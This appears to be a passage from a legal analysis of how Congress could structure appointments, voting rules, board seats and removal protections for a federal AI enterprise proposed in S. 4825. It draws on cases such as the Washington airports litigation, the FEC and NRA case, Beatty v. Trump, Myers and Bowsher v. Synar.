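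Because that reasoning resolved the case, the Court did not have to decide whether congressional leaders may supply the names. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019) had raised only whether the members were officers of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico's Financial Oversight and Management Board* (2020) later described the decision as support for creating offices without Senate confirmation when their holders perform mainly local duties in the territories.

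A federal AI commission could not make such an argument. S. 4825 puts its commission inside the Treasury, gives it a federal fund and has it vote shares in companies that operate nationally. Its members would be officers of the United States, and probably principal officers, since they would have no obvious supervisor other than the President.

The opinion still offers some support for defenders of lists. The First Congress had the President choose the upper house of the Northwest Territory's legislature from lists supplied by the elected lower house, and the Court treats that Congress's practice as strong evidence of the Constitution's meaning. But those were local legislators, and the list came from a local assembly. The Court also repeats Hamilton's point about blame and says that the framers gave the President the main responsibility for nominations, which supports opponents of lists.

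Copying the Puerto Rico incentive would not work for the commissioners either, because Congress cannot waive Senate confirmation for principal officers. It might work for inferior officers, for whom Senate consent is optional. A statute could perhaps require a Senate vote on the enterprise's head of security unless the President picks from a congressional list. No court has ruled on that arrangement, and a challenger would argue that it still gives congressional leaders a share in appointments.

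### What the Senate can demand

The Senate can check the President's choice directly by rejecting a nominee, delaying a vote or never holding one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free markets and limited government, presents this as part of a constitutional exchange in which Presidents may fire their subordinates at will, but the important ones must first get through a process that involves Congress.

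The Senate's power to reject nominees is useful mainly because it lets senators bargain. On commissions with party limits, Presidents have often accepted the opposing party's suggestions for its seats in return for smoother confirmations. This resembles choosing from a list, but the President agrees to it case by case and can stop doing so. Senators can also ask a nominee to promise, for example, that outside experts will test each model before release. Such promises have political weight but no legal force, and after *Slaughter* a President could probably dismiss a commissioner for keeping one.

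One senator can sometimes slow a nomination. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* that Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a group of nominees the Senate would vote on together. A nomination handled separately takes more floor time, but it can still succeed. Confirmation requires only a simple majority, so a President whose party controls the Senate has much less to fear.

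Congress can strengthen the Senate's position through the statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may require Senate consent for inferior officers as well. S. 4825 makes little use of this option. The commission's chairperson picks its executive director, subject to the other commissioners' approval, and the commission chooses the companies' board members. The Senate votes on none of them, although the board members would be closest to decisions about training and release.

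This part of the bill may also be unconstitutional. If the board representatives count as officers, the commission could appoint them only if it were the head of a department. The Supreme Court said in Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010) that a department is a freestanding part of the executive branch. A commission inside the Treasury is not freestanding, so the power would probably have to go to the Treasury Secretary.

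The length and timing of terms also affect the Senate's influence. Under S. 4825, commissioners who took office together would all leave five years later, and the bill does not let them stay until their successors take office. The Senate could then leave the whole commission vacant by confirming nobody. Staggered terms would give the Senate a smaller but more regular say in who serves.

### Making empty seats count

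A vacancy matters to a President only if it stops the board from acting. S. 4825 does not set a quorum (the minimum number of commissioners who must take part) or say how many votes a decision needs. Congress could add a quorum and require a supermajority for important decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists both among the options that seem to remain after *Slaughter*, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

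Suppose a seven-member board runs the enterprise, and four of its members are allies of the President. Under an ordinary rule, four members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. A stricter rule would require five votes to release a model, no matter how many seats are empty.

| Members in office | Ordinary rule | Five-vote rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seven: four allies and three others | The allies can approve a release alone | The allies need one more vote |
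| Four: the President has dismissed the three others | The allies can approve a release alone | Nobody can approve a release |
| Five: the Senate has then confirmed one more ally | The allies can approve a release alone | The allies can approve a release alone |

The President loses nothing by dismissing the three other members under the ordinary rule, but under the five-vote rule each dismissal removes a possible fifth vote. The President can get that vote by persuading one of the three or by getting a new member through the Senate. So the rule makes dismissals much less useful, although it does not protect anyone's job. This effect ends once the Senate confirms a fifth ally, who could be an independent and so stay within the party limit. The threat of dismissal may also be enough to change a member's vote.

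The voting rule has to be worded exactly, and writing "five votes" avoids disputes over what counts as a majority when seats are empty. The Puerto Rico law requires a majority of the board's "full appointed membership" for its most serious decisions, such as approving a budget. If four members of a seven-seat board left, lawyers could argue about whether the remaining three were a majority of the membership. The question could arise in practice, since President Trump tried to dismiss several members of the Puerto Rico board in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Attempted Dismissals of Members of Puerto Rico’s Financial Oversight and Management Board* describes.

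The statute should also cover temporary appointments. The Office of Legal Counsel said in 1996 that a President may name acting officials when Congress has not restricted this. The current vacancies law does not let the President put acting members on boards that govern independent agencies or government corporations, but that limit might not apply to a commission inside the Treasury. Congress could specify that only Senate-confirmed members count toward the five votes. The Constitution also lets the President make appointments during a Senate recess, but the Senate usually prevents them by holding brief sessions every few days.

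### The cost of paralysis

Courts enforce quorum rules, sometimes with serious disruption. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, needs three members to issue decisions. It worked with two for 27 months and decided almost 600 cases before the Supreme Court held in New Process Steel v. NLRB (2010) that two were not enough. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox, which again left the board with two members and unable to decide cases for most of that year.

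The Wilcox dismissal also shows that paralysis does not deter every President. One who wanted less enforcement of labor law would have had little reason to fill the empty seats quickly. Whether a President would mind a paralyzed AI board depends on what the enterprise can still do without the board's votes. If releasing a model takes five votes, a board with four members can release nothing, and a President who wants the new model has to negotiate with the Senate. But if withdrawing a model already in use also takes five votes, that board cannot stop a dangerous model from running.

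Under S. 4825, a paralyzed commission would mostly help the private owners, which is not what Sanders wants. The commission holds half of each company's shares, and if it could not vote them, the other shareholders might make the decisions. Where a company's rules require more than half the shares for a valid meeting, the existing directors might stay on.

A better rule would require more votes for steps that nobody can reverse than for steps that reduce risk. Publishing a model's weights could take five votes, while the chief executive alone could halt a training run or cut off access, with the board reviewing the decision within days. Ordinary business, such as paying staff and keeping the data centers secure, should need no board vote. Setting a very high threshold for every decision would also make a lawsuit more likely, because the Office of Legal Counsel reads the Supreme Court's cases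 as forbidding laws that prevent the executive branch from doing its constitutional work. A President could argue that a law requiring all seven board members to approve every decision does exactly that.

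## Can members of Congress or their agents sit on its board?

Members of Congress cannot vote on the board of a federal AI enterprise, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise (1991). In that case, Congress had put its own members on a board above the airports' managers when it gave up control of Washington's two federal airports in 1986. Members probably cannot hold nonvoting seats either, though the law on that point comes mainly from one appeals court. They can sit on a separate advisory panel if it cannot hold up the enterprise's decisions.

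### Nine legislators and two airports

In the mid-1980s the federal government still ran National Airport, close to the Capitol, and Dulles, in rural Virginia. National had most of the traffic and earned all the profit. The Secretary of Transportation wanted to hand both airports to a regional authority, which could sell tax-exempt bonds to pay for new terminals. An advisory commission proposed a board of eleven directors. The governors of Virginia and Maryland and the mayor of Washington would choose ten, and the President would appoint one with the Senate's consent. The commission recommended that no director hold political office.

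Some members of the House objected because they feared that a local authority would move flights from National to Dulles to satisfy people who lived under National's flight paths. The drafters responded by adding a review board of legislators who could veto the authority's major decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Citizens for Abate. of A. Noise v. Airports Auth* (1989), the Transportation Department asked the Justice Department about several versions, and John Bolton, then an assistant attorney general, found only one of three constitutional. The Senate settled on a version in which the legislators would serve "in their individual capacities, as representatives of users" of the airports. Congress passed it in October 1986 as part of an appropriations rider.

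The Board of Review had nine seats, all for members of Congress. Eight had to come from four committees that dealt with transportation or spending. The airport directors formally appointed the members from lists supplied by the Speaker and the Senate's President pro tempore. Legislators from Maryland, Virginia and Washington, whose constituents were affected by aircraft noise, could not serve.

The directors had to submit five kinds of decision to the Board of Review before they took effect: the annual budget, bond issues, regulations, the master plan for the airports, and the choice of chief executive. The legislators could veto any of these and could require the directors to consider and vote on any other airport matter. At an AI enterprise, the same powers would cover the training budget, borrowing for data centers, access rules, the long-term plan for computing capacity, and the choice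 of its head.

Congress also protected the Board of Review with what lawyers came to call a "drop-dead" clause. If a court stopped the board from working, the directors would lose the power to make any decision it reviewed.

In 1988 the directors adopted a master plan that included a new terminal at National, and the Board of Review did not veto it. A residents' group and two people who lived under the flight paths then sued. The legislators had never used their veto against the residents, but the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the directors had drawn up the plan knowing it could be vetoed. Someone harmed by an AI enterprise's decisions might likewise be able to challenge a congressional veto before anyone had used it.

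### Why the veto failed whatever anyone called it

In *Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1990), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals panel held that the Board of Review was Congress's agent and that its work was executive. Justice Stevens, writing for six members of the U.S. Supreme Court, saw no need to decide whether the Board's veto power was executive or legislative. If it was executive, Congress could not give it to its own members or agents. If it was legislative, Congress could use it only through passage by both houses and presentment to the President, as the Court had held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and a vote by the Board's nine legislators did not meet that requirement.

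If nine legislators vetoed the release of a federal AI model, the veto would be unlawful whether the enterprise's lawyers described it as an operating decision or as national policy on which models the public may have.

The Court did not doubt that Congress could control the airports by passing laws. Congress could write detailed rules itself, or it could set general standards and leave the managerial decisions to the executive branch. But it could not hand over the management and then have a few of its own members supervise it. Congress can likewise pass a law forbidding an AI enterprise from publishing model weights.

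One precedent Stevens relied on, Springer v. Philippine Islands (1928), involved an arrangement very similar to a federal AI enterprise. The legislature of the Philippines, then an American territory, had created a committee of two legislators and one executive official to vote the government's shares in companies it owned. The Court held that controlling the management of those companies was executive work, which legislators could not do. Senator Sanders' bill, S. 4825, would give its commission much the same job. Congress could not fill that commission with its own members, even if the executive branch also had a seat.

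### Three defenses

The airport authority mainly argued that Virginia and Washington, D.C. had created the Board of Review, because they had set up the authority under their own laws and the authority had established the board through its bylaws. The U.S. Supreme Court looked at who had required the board. Congress had made it a condition of the transfer, specified its powers in detail, and restricted membership to members of Congress. Even the Justice Department, which supported the board, would not rely on this argument alone, warning that it would open "a massive loophole". Congress could not get around the ruling by leasing federal data centers to an AI authority chartered by Virginia on condition that Virginia put nine members of Congress over it.

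The statute also undercut the claim that the nine members of Congress served as individual travelers. It did not require them to use the airports, but it did require eight of them to sit on particular committees. A member who lost the committee post would also lose the board seat, which in the majority's view gave Congress an effective power of removal. Speeches in the House weakened the claim further, because several members had assured their colleagues that Congress would keep control. One said, "We are getting our cake and eating it too." Calling legislators "representatives of AI users" in a new statute would probably work no better.

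The last defense was that Congress did not have to give the airports up, so it could attach conditions when it did. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court had let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to drink. But *Dole* concerned the division of power between the federal government and the states, and a state can protect its own powers and bargain some of them away. The separation of powers protects the public, so a state cannot waive it in return for a lease. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not waive it by accepting a senator on its board in exchange for federal money or computing power, at least if the senator would be helping to exercise federal power.

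### Justice White's dissent

Justice White, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Marshall, thought the majority had undone a reasonable bargain that everyone with a right to object had accepted. Congress had passed it, the President had signed it, Virginia and the District of Columbia had changed their laws to carry it out, and the Justice Department defended it in court. White said the Supreme Court had never before used the separation of powers to strike down a body that neither Congress nor the executive opposed.

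White also had some historical support. The Constitutional Convention had rejected a ban on holding state and federal office at the same time, and several members of the First Congress also served as state legislators or judges. Nobody disputed that Virginia and the District of Columbia could have put members of Congress on an airport board on their own. White could not see why the same board became unlawful because Congress had proposed it and offered a lease in return.

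He also did not accept that Congress controlled the nine members. They had six-year terms, the airport directors could dismiss them for cause, and none had lost a seat for leaving a committee. He thought fear of an overbearing legislature was out of date. Congress had spent the twentieth century handing power to the executive branch, and a President who felt threatened by a congressional board could veto the bill that created it.

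Supporters of congressional seats on an AI board would rely most on White's point about the balance of power. They worry about a President having sole control of frontier AI, and a few legislators on the board look like a modest precaution by comparison.

The majority answered that the agreement of governments does not matter when the rule exists to protect the people they govern. It also reasoned that the federal government gives states so many benefits, with so many conditions attached, that Congress could use similar boards to keep control of "virtually every aspect of national policy".

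White put too much trust in the veto. In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a large transportation law, one title of which created a second version of the airport board. He said as he signed it that his administration thought the new board violated the Appointments Clause, but he left the problem to the courts. A President who wanted a federal AI enterprise badly enough might sign away part of its management in the same way, and later Presidents would inherit the arrangement. White's dissent is stronger on the states' freedom to make their own arrangements, but that would matter little to an enterprise the federal government owns. The present Court took a broad view of presidential control in *Slaughter* and seems very unlikely to agree with White.

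### The repaired board

Congress amended the airport law within six months of losing the case. It removed the veto and the requirement that board members be members of Congress, but it kept much of the rest and added to it.

| | Board of 1986 | Board of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could serve | Members of Congress, eight of the nine from named committees | Frequent users of the airports with aviation experience, registered to vote outside the region |
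| Who supplied the names | Speaker and President pro tempore | The same |
| Who could remove members | Congress, in effect, through committee assignments | The airport directors, for cause, by a two-thirds vote |
| Power over decisions | Veto | "Recommendations", with a long delay if the directors refused |
| Decisions covered | Budget, bonds, regulations, master plan, chief executive | The same, plus contracts, terminal design and land deals |
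| Right to attend directors' meetings | Not provided | Yes, without a vote |

The residents' group sued again, and this time the Justice Department took its side. Judge Green (1994), in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority*, ruled at trial that the new board was still Congress's agent and that the way its members were appointed also violated the Appointments Clause. On appeal, Judge Buckley (1994) agreed that the board was Congress's agent but did not decide the appointments question.

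Buckley paid more attention to how the new board worked than to its formal rules. Eight of its nine appointees were members of Congress from committees that dealt with aviation, and the ninth was a former Secretary of Transportation. The board had at least ten "legislative days" to review a decision, not counting weekends, holidays and recesses. He could think of no reason for this except the convenience of legislators. The directors could ask for more names if they disliked a list of candidates. But if more than four of the nine seats were empty while lists were pending, the directors lost their power to make any decision the board could review, and he had little doubt that they would give in.

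The authority argued that a board without a veto merely gave advice. Under the amended law, though, directors who rejected a recommendation had to send the decision to Congress and wait 60 legislative days, which meant at least three months and sometimes six. Airports cannot easily postpone their budgets and contracts for that long, and a delay could cost millions of dollars, so the directors would usually do as the board recommended. The board could also hold up an urgent contract until the directors gave in on an unrelated matter. Buckley accepted that Congress may press agencies hard through hearings, budgets and direct contact, but he distinguished persuasion from coercion and concluded that this board's power was coercive.

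The authority compared the delay to an ordinary report-and-wait provision, which gives Congress time to legislate before a decision takes effect. Those provisions apply automatically to every decision of a given kind, whereas the Board of Review chose which decisions would wait, which gave it bargaining power.

A closer comparison was a federal contracting law that lets a losing bidder complain to the Comptroller General, who works for Congress. The complaint pauses the contract for up to 90 working days. Two appeals courts had upheld this arrangement, but Buckley found important differences. An outsider has to start the contracting process, while the board could act without a complaint. The agency can also override the pause if it has an urgent need, but the airport directors could not override the board. One of the two courts had also stressed that the Comptroller General may not consider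 whether the purchase is wise.

He admitted that the question was close, and he based his decision on the board's powers taken together, though he said the power to delay was the deciding factor. So *Hechinger* does not show that each feature of the second board would be unlawful by itself.

Congress did not create a third version of the Board of Review. The *Kerpen Appendix* (2019), a Supreme Court filing in a later case about the authority, describes how the board was dismantled after its two defeats in court, leaving the directors in control. Under *49 USC 49106*, the authority is now independent of the U.S. government.

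The drop-dead clause is the part an AI statute should most clearly leave out. When Green struck down the second board, the clause took away the directors' power to adopt budgets or sign contracts, and she wrote of "immediate jeopardy" to operations at both airports. Under the same clause, an AI enterprise could be unable to fund its security or tighten its access rules because a court had ruled against a board seat. A better statute would let the rest of the board keep working if a court strikes down any seat.

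### Seats without a vote

When Congress rebuilt the Federal Election Commission (FEC) after *Buckley*, it kept the nonvoting seats of the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. Both officials worked for Congress but were not legislators. They lost their seats as a result of a case the commission brought against the National Rifle Association.

In *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund*, Judge Silberman (1993) held that Congress had exceeded its authority by placing its agents on the Federal Election Commission, even as nonvoting members. The commission had won a $40,000 penalty at trial over $415,744.72 that the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm transferred to its political action committee. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw the case out without deciding whether the transfer was legal. The association did not have to show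 that either agent had affected the decision to sue.

The court could think of no reason for Congress to want its agents present except to exercise some influence. Even if they never spoke, their presence would send the commissioners a "tacit message". Judge Buckley relied on these passages the following year, when he considered the airport board's right to attend directors' meetings.

The commission appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. At oral argument in *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund*, its lawyer stressed that six people appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate made every decision. The justices never ruled on that argument, because the commission needed the Solicitor General's permission to bring that kind of case to the Supreme Court on its own and did not have it. By then the commission had reconstituted itself with six members. In 1995 the Justice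 Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further than the ruling the commission had appealed, concluding that Congress could not give one of its members or agents even a nonvoting seat on a federal arbitration panel.

The D.C. Circuit's rule is strict, excluding even a clerk who stays silent. It seems odd to treat the clerk as a greater threat to the Constitution than the chair of an appropriations committee, who can telephone an agency head and complain, but a person inside the meeting hears the directors' doubts before they decide and can report back in time for somebody to pressure them. Such early knowledge would be very useful to anyone trying to influence an AI board's decision on whether to release a model.

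The Supreme Court might someday be more permissive, but drafters would be unwise to count on it. The commission lost its case against the association because its members included two people who had no vote. If an AI enterprise's board had two congressional observers and cut off a company for misusing a model, the company's lawyers would make the same argument.

### The ban on holding two offices

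Article I bars members of Congress from holding federal office while they serve. This ban reaches cases the airport ruling does not, because that ruling is about Congress keeping power for itself. Suppose Congress leaves the choice entirely to the President, who appoints a friendly senator to the AI enterprise's board, and the Senate properly confirms the appointment. Congress has kept no power, but the senator would still have to leave Congress to take the job.

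A voting seat on a board that runs a federal enterprise very probably counts as a federal office. A nonvoting seat is harder to classify because it carries little authority of its own, and its defenders could describe it as an extra duty for a sitting legislator rather than a second office.

Courts have had several chances to settle this question but have not done so. In the airport case, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide it. Justice White wrote that if the Board of Review really exercised federal executive power, the ban would have easily settled the case, and he took the majority's silence as a sign that it was uneasy about its own theory. The residents raised the ban again in 1994, but Green decided the case on other grounds.

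The lack of rulings is partly due to how few people can sue. In Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War (1974), the Supreme Court held that citizens could not challenge members of Congress for holding commissions in the military reserves, because the citizens had suffered no injury of their own. An AI enterprise would create plaintiffs with more obvious injuries, such as a company that lost access to a model by the vote of a board that included a sitting senator.

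### The Smithsonian and the Kennedy Center

Legislators sit on some federal boards. The best-known example is the Smithsonian Institution's Board of Regents, which is nearly as old as the Smithsonian itself, founded by Congress in 1846. Three senators and three representatives serve on it with the Vice President, the Chief Justice and nine private citizens. The Kennedy Center, Washington's national performing arts center, is formally a bureau of the Smithsonian with its own trustees. The President appoints some of them, and others, including members of Congress, serve ex officio, meaning they hold the seat because of another position.

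The Kennedy Center seats have recently been in court. In February 2025 President Trump replaced several trustees and appointed himself, and the new board elected him chair. In May the board changed its bylaws so that ex officio trustees could no longer vote. Representative Joyce Beatty, an Ohio Democrat and one of those trustees, joined a meeting remotely that December and learned that the board was about to add Trump's name to the building. When she tried to object, she found that somebody had muted her, and the board then declared the vote unanimous.

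Beatty sued, and expanded her suit after Trump announced a two-year closure of the center. In March 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper ordered the board to let her speak at its next meeting but did not require it to let her vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Orders Trump's Name Off Kennedy Center, Halts Closure*. On May 29, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Beatty v. Trump* (2026), he restored the ex officio trustees' votes, ordered the removal of Trump's name, and blocked the closure until the board had considered it properly.

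Cooper found it a fairly close question whether ex officio trustees may vote, because the Kennedy Center statute does not specify who may. But the statute gives all trustees the usual powers of a trustee and does not otherwise distinguish ex officio trustees from the rest. He added that "ex officio" does not mean "nonvoting", though people often use it that way. He also reasoned that if the board could strip some trustees of their votes, it could strip any of them, until only the twelve needed for a quorum could vote.

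In July, three D.C. Circuit judges refused in *Beatty v. Trump* (2026) to suspend the ruling during the appeal. In August the board voted to put Trump's name back on the building, according to Beatty's account in CBS News' *Kennedy Center board votes to put Trump's name back* (2026). The appeal was still pending at the end of November, when Democracy Defenders Action, an advocacy group on her side, described her latest brief in *Rep. Beatty Urges DC Circuit to Uphold Rulings Barring Trump’s Name* (2026).

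Beatty's victory offers only limited support for putting members of Congress on an AI board. Both sides treated her right to vote as a question of what the statute meant, so Cooper did not have to decide whether the Constitution lets a representative vote on a board like the Kennedy Center's. The appeal is before the court that decided the NRA case. If that decision applies to every body with executive powers, the Kennedy Center's congressional seats look vulnerable to challenge, because its trustees sign contracts, hire staff and plan major repairs.

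The seats still have a reasonable defense. The trustees mostly put on performances and look after a memorial, and they hold the property in trust. *Buckley* allows people who are not officers to do work far enough from administering and enforcing the law, and running a concert hall may be as good an example as there is. As Cooper noted, the D.C. Circuit has also held that the Smithsonian is not an "agency" under the main statute on administrative procedure, although the Constitution may well define executive power more broadly than that statute defines an agency. Little of this would apply to an enterprise that decides which companies and foreign governments may use a dangerous model.

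Beatty's case shows that a board seat can be useful even to someone who always loses the vote. Cooper pointed out that restoring her vote was unlikely to change any outcome, because the President's appointees greatly outnumber the ex officio trustees. But the seat gave her legal duties toward the center, and the board's interference with those duties gave her the right to sue. Members of Congress who merely disapprove of an agency's actions usually have no such right.

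### Three designs for an AI board

**Legislators with votes.** Suppose an AI enterprise has a seven-member board with five presidential appointees and two members of Congress, one from each party. This design is unconstitutional even though the appointees can outvote the legislators, because the rule against giving executive power to members of Congress has no exception for a minority of seats. If releasing a model took five votes, the two legislators could also block a release together whenever even one appointee declined to support it.

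None of the obvious adjustments would make this board lawful. Under the airport case, describing the legislators as private citizens or using a state charter would not solve the problem, and the office-holding ban would probably bar them even if the President chose them freely. Congress could require some directors to have legislative experience and let the President nominate former members. That would be lawful in most cases, but former members would have no obligation to Congress.

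**Legislators who observe.** Two committee chairs attend board meetings and may speak but not vote. This arrangement directly conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the FEC, and that court's rulings bind the federal trial court in Washington, where people often sue federal agencies. Barring the chairs from speaking would not help, since the court thought that even silent observers exert influence. Sending congressional staff instead would not help either, because the two people in the FEC case worked for Congress.

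The directors could probably still invite a committee chair to a particular meeting. Because they could withdraw the invitation, it would be much more like a briefing than a seat on the board. It would also be of little use to Congress when its relations with the board were bad, which is when Congress would most want to attend.

Congress could instead set up a separate advisory panel within the legislative branch, made up of legislators, outside experts chosen by congressional leaders, or both. The panel would study the enterprise's reports and publish its advice, including advice not to release a model. This is as lawful as publishing risk assessments. The managers would have good reason to listen if some panel members also sat on the committees that write the enterprise's budget.

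Even a delay tied to the panel's advice would cause trouble. Suppose managers who rejected the advice had to wait 60 legislative days before releasing a model. At the pace of frontier releases, a wait of three to six months could make the model obsolete before anyone used it. The managers would nearly always give in, as Judge Buckley expected the airport directors to do. If every major release had to wait the same number of days regardless of the panel's advice, the panel could not offer a faster release in return for compliance. Congress should also keep the panel out of board meetings and give it no power over the board's agenda. Congress could probably require the managers to answer the panel's advice in writing, so long as they remained free to reject it.

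Congress could go further by allowing complaints to pause a release, as the contracting law does for contracts. If an outside researcher complained that the enterprise had skipped a safety test required by statute, the release would pause for a short fixed period while the panel investigated. The panel could consider only whether the enterprise had followed the law, and the head of the enterprise could override the pause by explaining in writing why the release was urgent. Two appeals courts upheld the pause on contracts because of similar limits. No court has considered a pause on the release of an AI model, and a challenger would argue that holding back a major product is a much heavier burden than delaying a purchase.

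## Can Congress dismiss the managers, or stop the President from dismissing them?

Congress cannot dismiss the head of a federal AI enterprise except by impeachment, and it almost certainly cannot protect that person from dismissal by the President. The rule against Congress taking part in dismissals is a century old, and few judges now question it. Judges have disagreed far more about whether Congress may limit the President's reasons for a dismissal. The Supreme Court allowed such limits in 1935 and rejected them by six votes to three in June 2026.

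### The postmaster of Portland

An 1876 law required the President to get the Senate's consent to appoint or dismiss certain postmasters. President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost pay. Chief Justice Roberts wrote a century later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that nobody now knows why Wilson dismissed him.

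The Supreme Court ruled against Myers in Myers v. United States (1926). Chief Justice Taft, a former President, reasoned that a President can execute the laws only with the help of subordinates, and so must be able to dismiss "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Taft relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the First Congress set up the first executive departments. Some members thought that the Senate should consent to dismissals because it consented to appointments. James Madison argued that dismissal belonged to the executive power, and Congress eventually chose wording that assumed the President could dismiss the Secretary of Foreign Affairs without the Senate's consent.

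Congress departed from that view after the Civil War, during its fight with President Andrew Johnson. The Tenure of Office Act of 1867 required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss most officers. Johnson's successor, Ulysses Grant, disliked him but still asked Congress to repeal the act. "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" he asked. Congress repealed it in 1887 but left the postmaster law in place.

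A statute that let the President dismiss the head of an AI enterprise only with the Senate's consent would repeat the postmaster law. It would have no realistic chance in court, since even the three dissenters in *Slaughter* thought the 1867 act had gone too far.

*Myers* decided only that the Senate may not share in a dismissal. Taft's reasoning was much broader, though, and suggested that Congress could not restrict the President's power over such officers at all. For sixty years the Court mostly relied on the narrow holding, but *Slaughter* later adopted the broader reasoning.

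### An auditor who could overrule the President

In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named for its Senate sponsors, to bring the federal deficit down to zero by 1991. The act set a maximum deficit for each year. If the projected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, automatic spending cuts would follow, half from defense and half from other programs, with some programs exempt. The act laid down how officials would calculate the cuts:

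1. The directors of two budget offices, one serving the President and one serving Congress, each estimated the deficit and worked out the cuts program by program.
2. They sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, Congress's audit agency.
3. The Comptroller General considered their figures, reached his own conclusions and reported to the President.
4. The President had to order exactly the cuts in the Comptroller General's report, and could "not modify or recalculate" them.
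5. Congress then had a limited time to pass other savings. If it did not, the cuts took effect.

The problem was the Comptroller General's role. The President and the Senate choose the Comptroller General, but a 1921 law allowed Congress to dismiss one, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which both houses pass and the President signs or vetoes, like a bill. Before using a joint resolution, Congress had to give notice and hold a hearing, and it needed one of five grounds: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or other conduct involving moral turpitude. Congress had never tried to remove a Comptroller General this way.

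Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma, who had voted against the deficit law, sued within hours of its signing. A union of federal employees whose members had lost a cost-of-living increase in their benefits also sued. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Comptroller General could not lawfully do the job the act had given him. Chief Justice Burger wrote for five of the seven justices in the majority.

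### Why the power to dismiss meant control

Burger reasoned that Congress may not execute the laws, so it cannot give that work to someone it controls. In his view, Congress controls anyone it can dismiss, because officials have to fear and obey whoever can remove them, regardless of who appointed them. He compared the removal clause to a legislative veto, which lets Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a law. If Congress could dismiss an official for a decision it disliked, or threaten to, it would have much the same power.

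The listed grounds did not persuade him that the Comptroller General was safe. "Inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" are broad terms, and Congress would interpret them. In 1787 the Constitutional Convention refused to let Congress impeach officials for "maladministration" after Madison objected that such a vague word would let the Senate keep or dismiss them as it pleased. If an AI statute used the same terms as the Comptroller General's, a hostile majority could call a manager's release of a model neglect of duty, or a refusal to release it inefficiency.

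Congress had never used the clause, but that also made no difference. The lower court had described a "here-and-now subservience", meaning that an official who wants to keep the job has a reason to please Congress from the first day. As with the airport board's unused veto, a company harmed by an AI manager's decision could sue without waiting for Congress to threaten to dismiss anyone.

The clause's defenders argued that the work was little more than arithmetic. Burger replied that the Comptroller General had to judge uncertain facts about the economy, decide what the act required, and give figures that bound the President. Interpreting a law in order to carry it out, he wrote, is "the very essence of 'execution' of the law". By that standard, an official who decides whether a federal model has passed a statutory safety test is executing the law, at least if the test leaves room for judgment.

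The Court took away the Comptroller General's new duties and left the removal clause in place. An AI statute that let Congress dismiss the enterprise's head would carry the same risk. A company that lost access to a federal model might persuade a court that the head had no authority to cut it off, because Congress could dismiss that person.

### Stevens, White and Blackmun

Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the result but thought Burger had given the wrong reason. Stevens saw no basis for assuming that Congress would abuse the five grounds. He noted that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for similar reasons, yet everyone considered them independent of the President.

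Stevens thought the Comptroller General's other duties made him an agent of Congress. Four of the five duties listed in the statute on investigating public spending expressly involved serving Congress. In laws of 1945, 1949 and 1950, Congress had also described the office as part of the legislative branch or as its agent. Stevens concluded that an agent of Congress cannot make policy that binds the nation, because Congress itself can do that only by passing a law.

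He avoided calling the work "executive" because he thought the label depended on who did it. For example, the deficit law had a fallback in case a court struck down the main procedure. A joint committee would put the budget directors' figures into a joint resolution and Congress would vote on it, so the same cuts would then be legislation.

The difference between Burger's and Stevens's reasoning matters for anyone who wants GAO to have real power over a federal AI enterprise. Suppose a statute let the Comptroller General set a binding limit on the computing power used in any training run. Repealing the 1921 removal clause might answer Burger's objection, but it would not answer Stevens's, because GAO would still work for Congress. Justice White objected that Stevens's test would cover too much, since many agencies, and even the President, must report to Congress. Stevens replied that GAO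 does more than report, and is practically Congress's permanent staff. His reply seems right, and a careful drafter would assume that a binding role for GAO must pass both tests.

White, dissenting, called the Court's approach "distressingly formalistic" and said the threat of removal was remote, because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses. With every member voting, Congress would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to dismiss an official whom the President wanted to keep, but only 218 representatives and 67 senators to impeach and convict one. Congress could also cut the Comptroller General's salary, shrink the agency or abolish the post through ordinary legislation, and White thought those powers gave it far more influence than the removal clause did.

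Burger's answer on the veto came in a footnote. Because Congress could override it, he read the clause as letting Congress act alone.

White also argued that any Congress can try to dismiss any official by joint resolution, whether or not an earlier law mentions the possibility. If that possibility makes an official subservient to Congress, then every official in the government is subservient to it. Burger did not really answer this. Perhaps the best reply is that officials need not fear such a resolution because it would be invalid, whereas a removal clause gives them reason to believe that Congress could lawfully dismiss them.

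White better understood how the office worked in practice, since no Comptroller General had ever faced a threat of removal. But it also follows from his argument that Congress would gain little from such a clause in an AI statute. If the President and Congress both want the head gone, the President can dismiss that person. The clause would matter only when the President wanted to keep the head. Its only advantage over impeachment would then be a wider choice of grounds, and it would require 72 more votes in the House.

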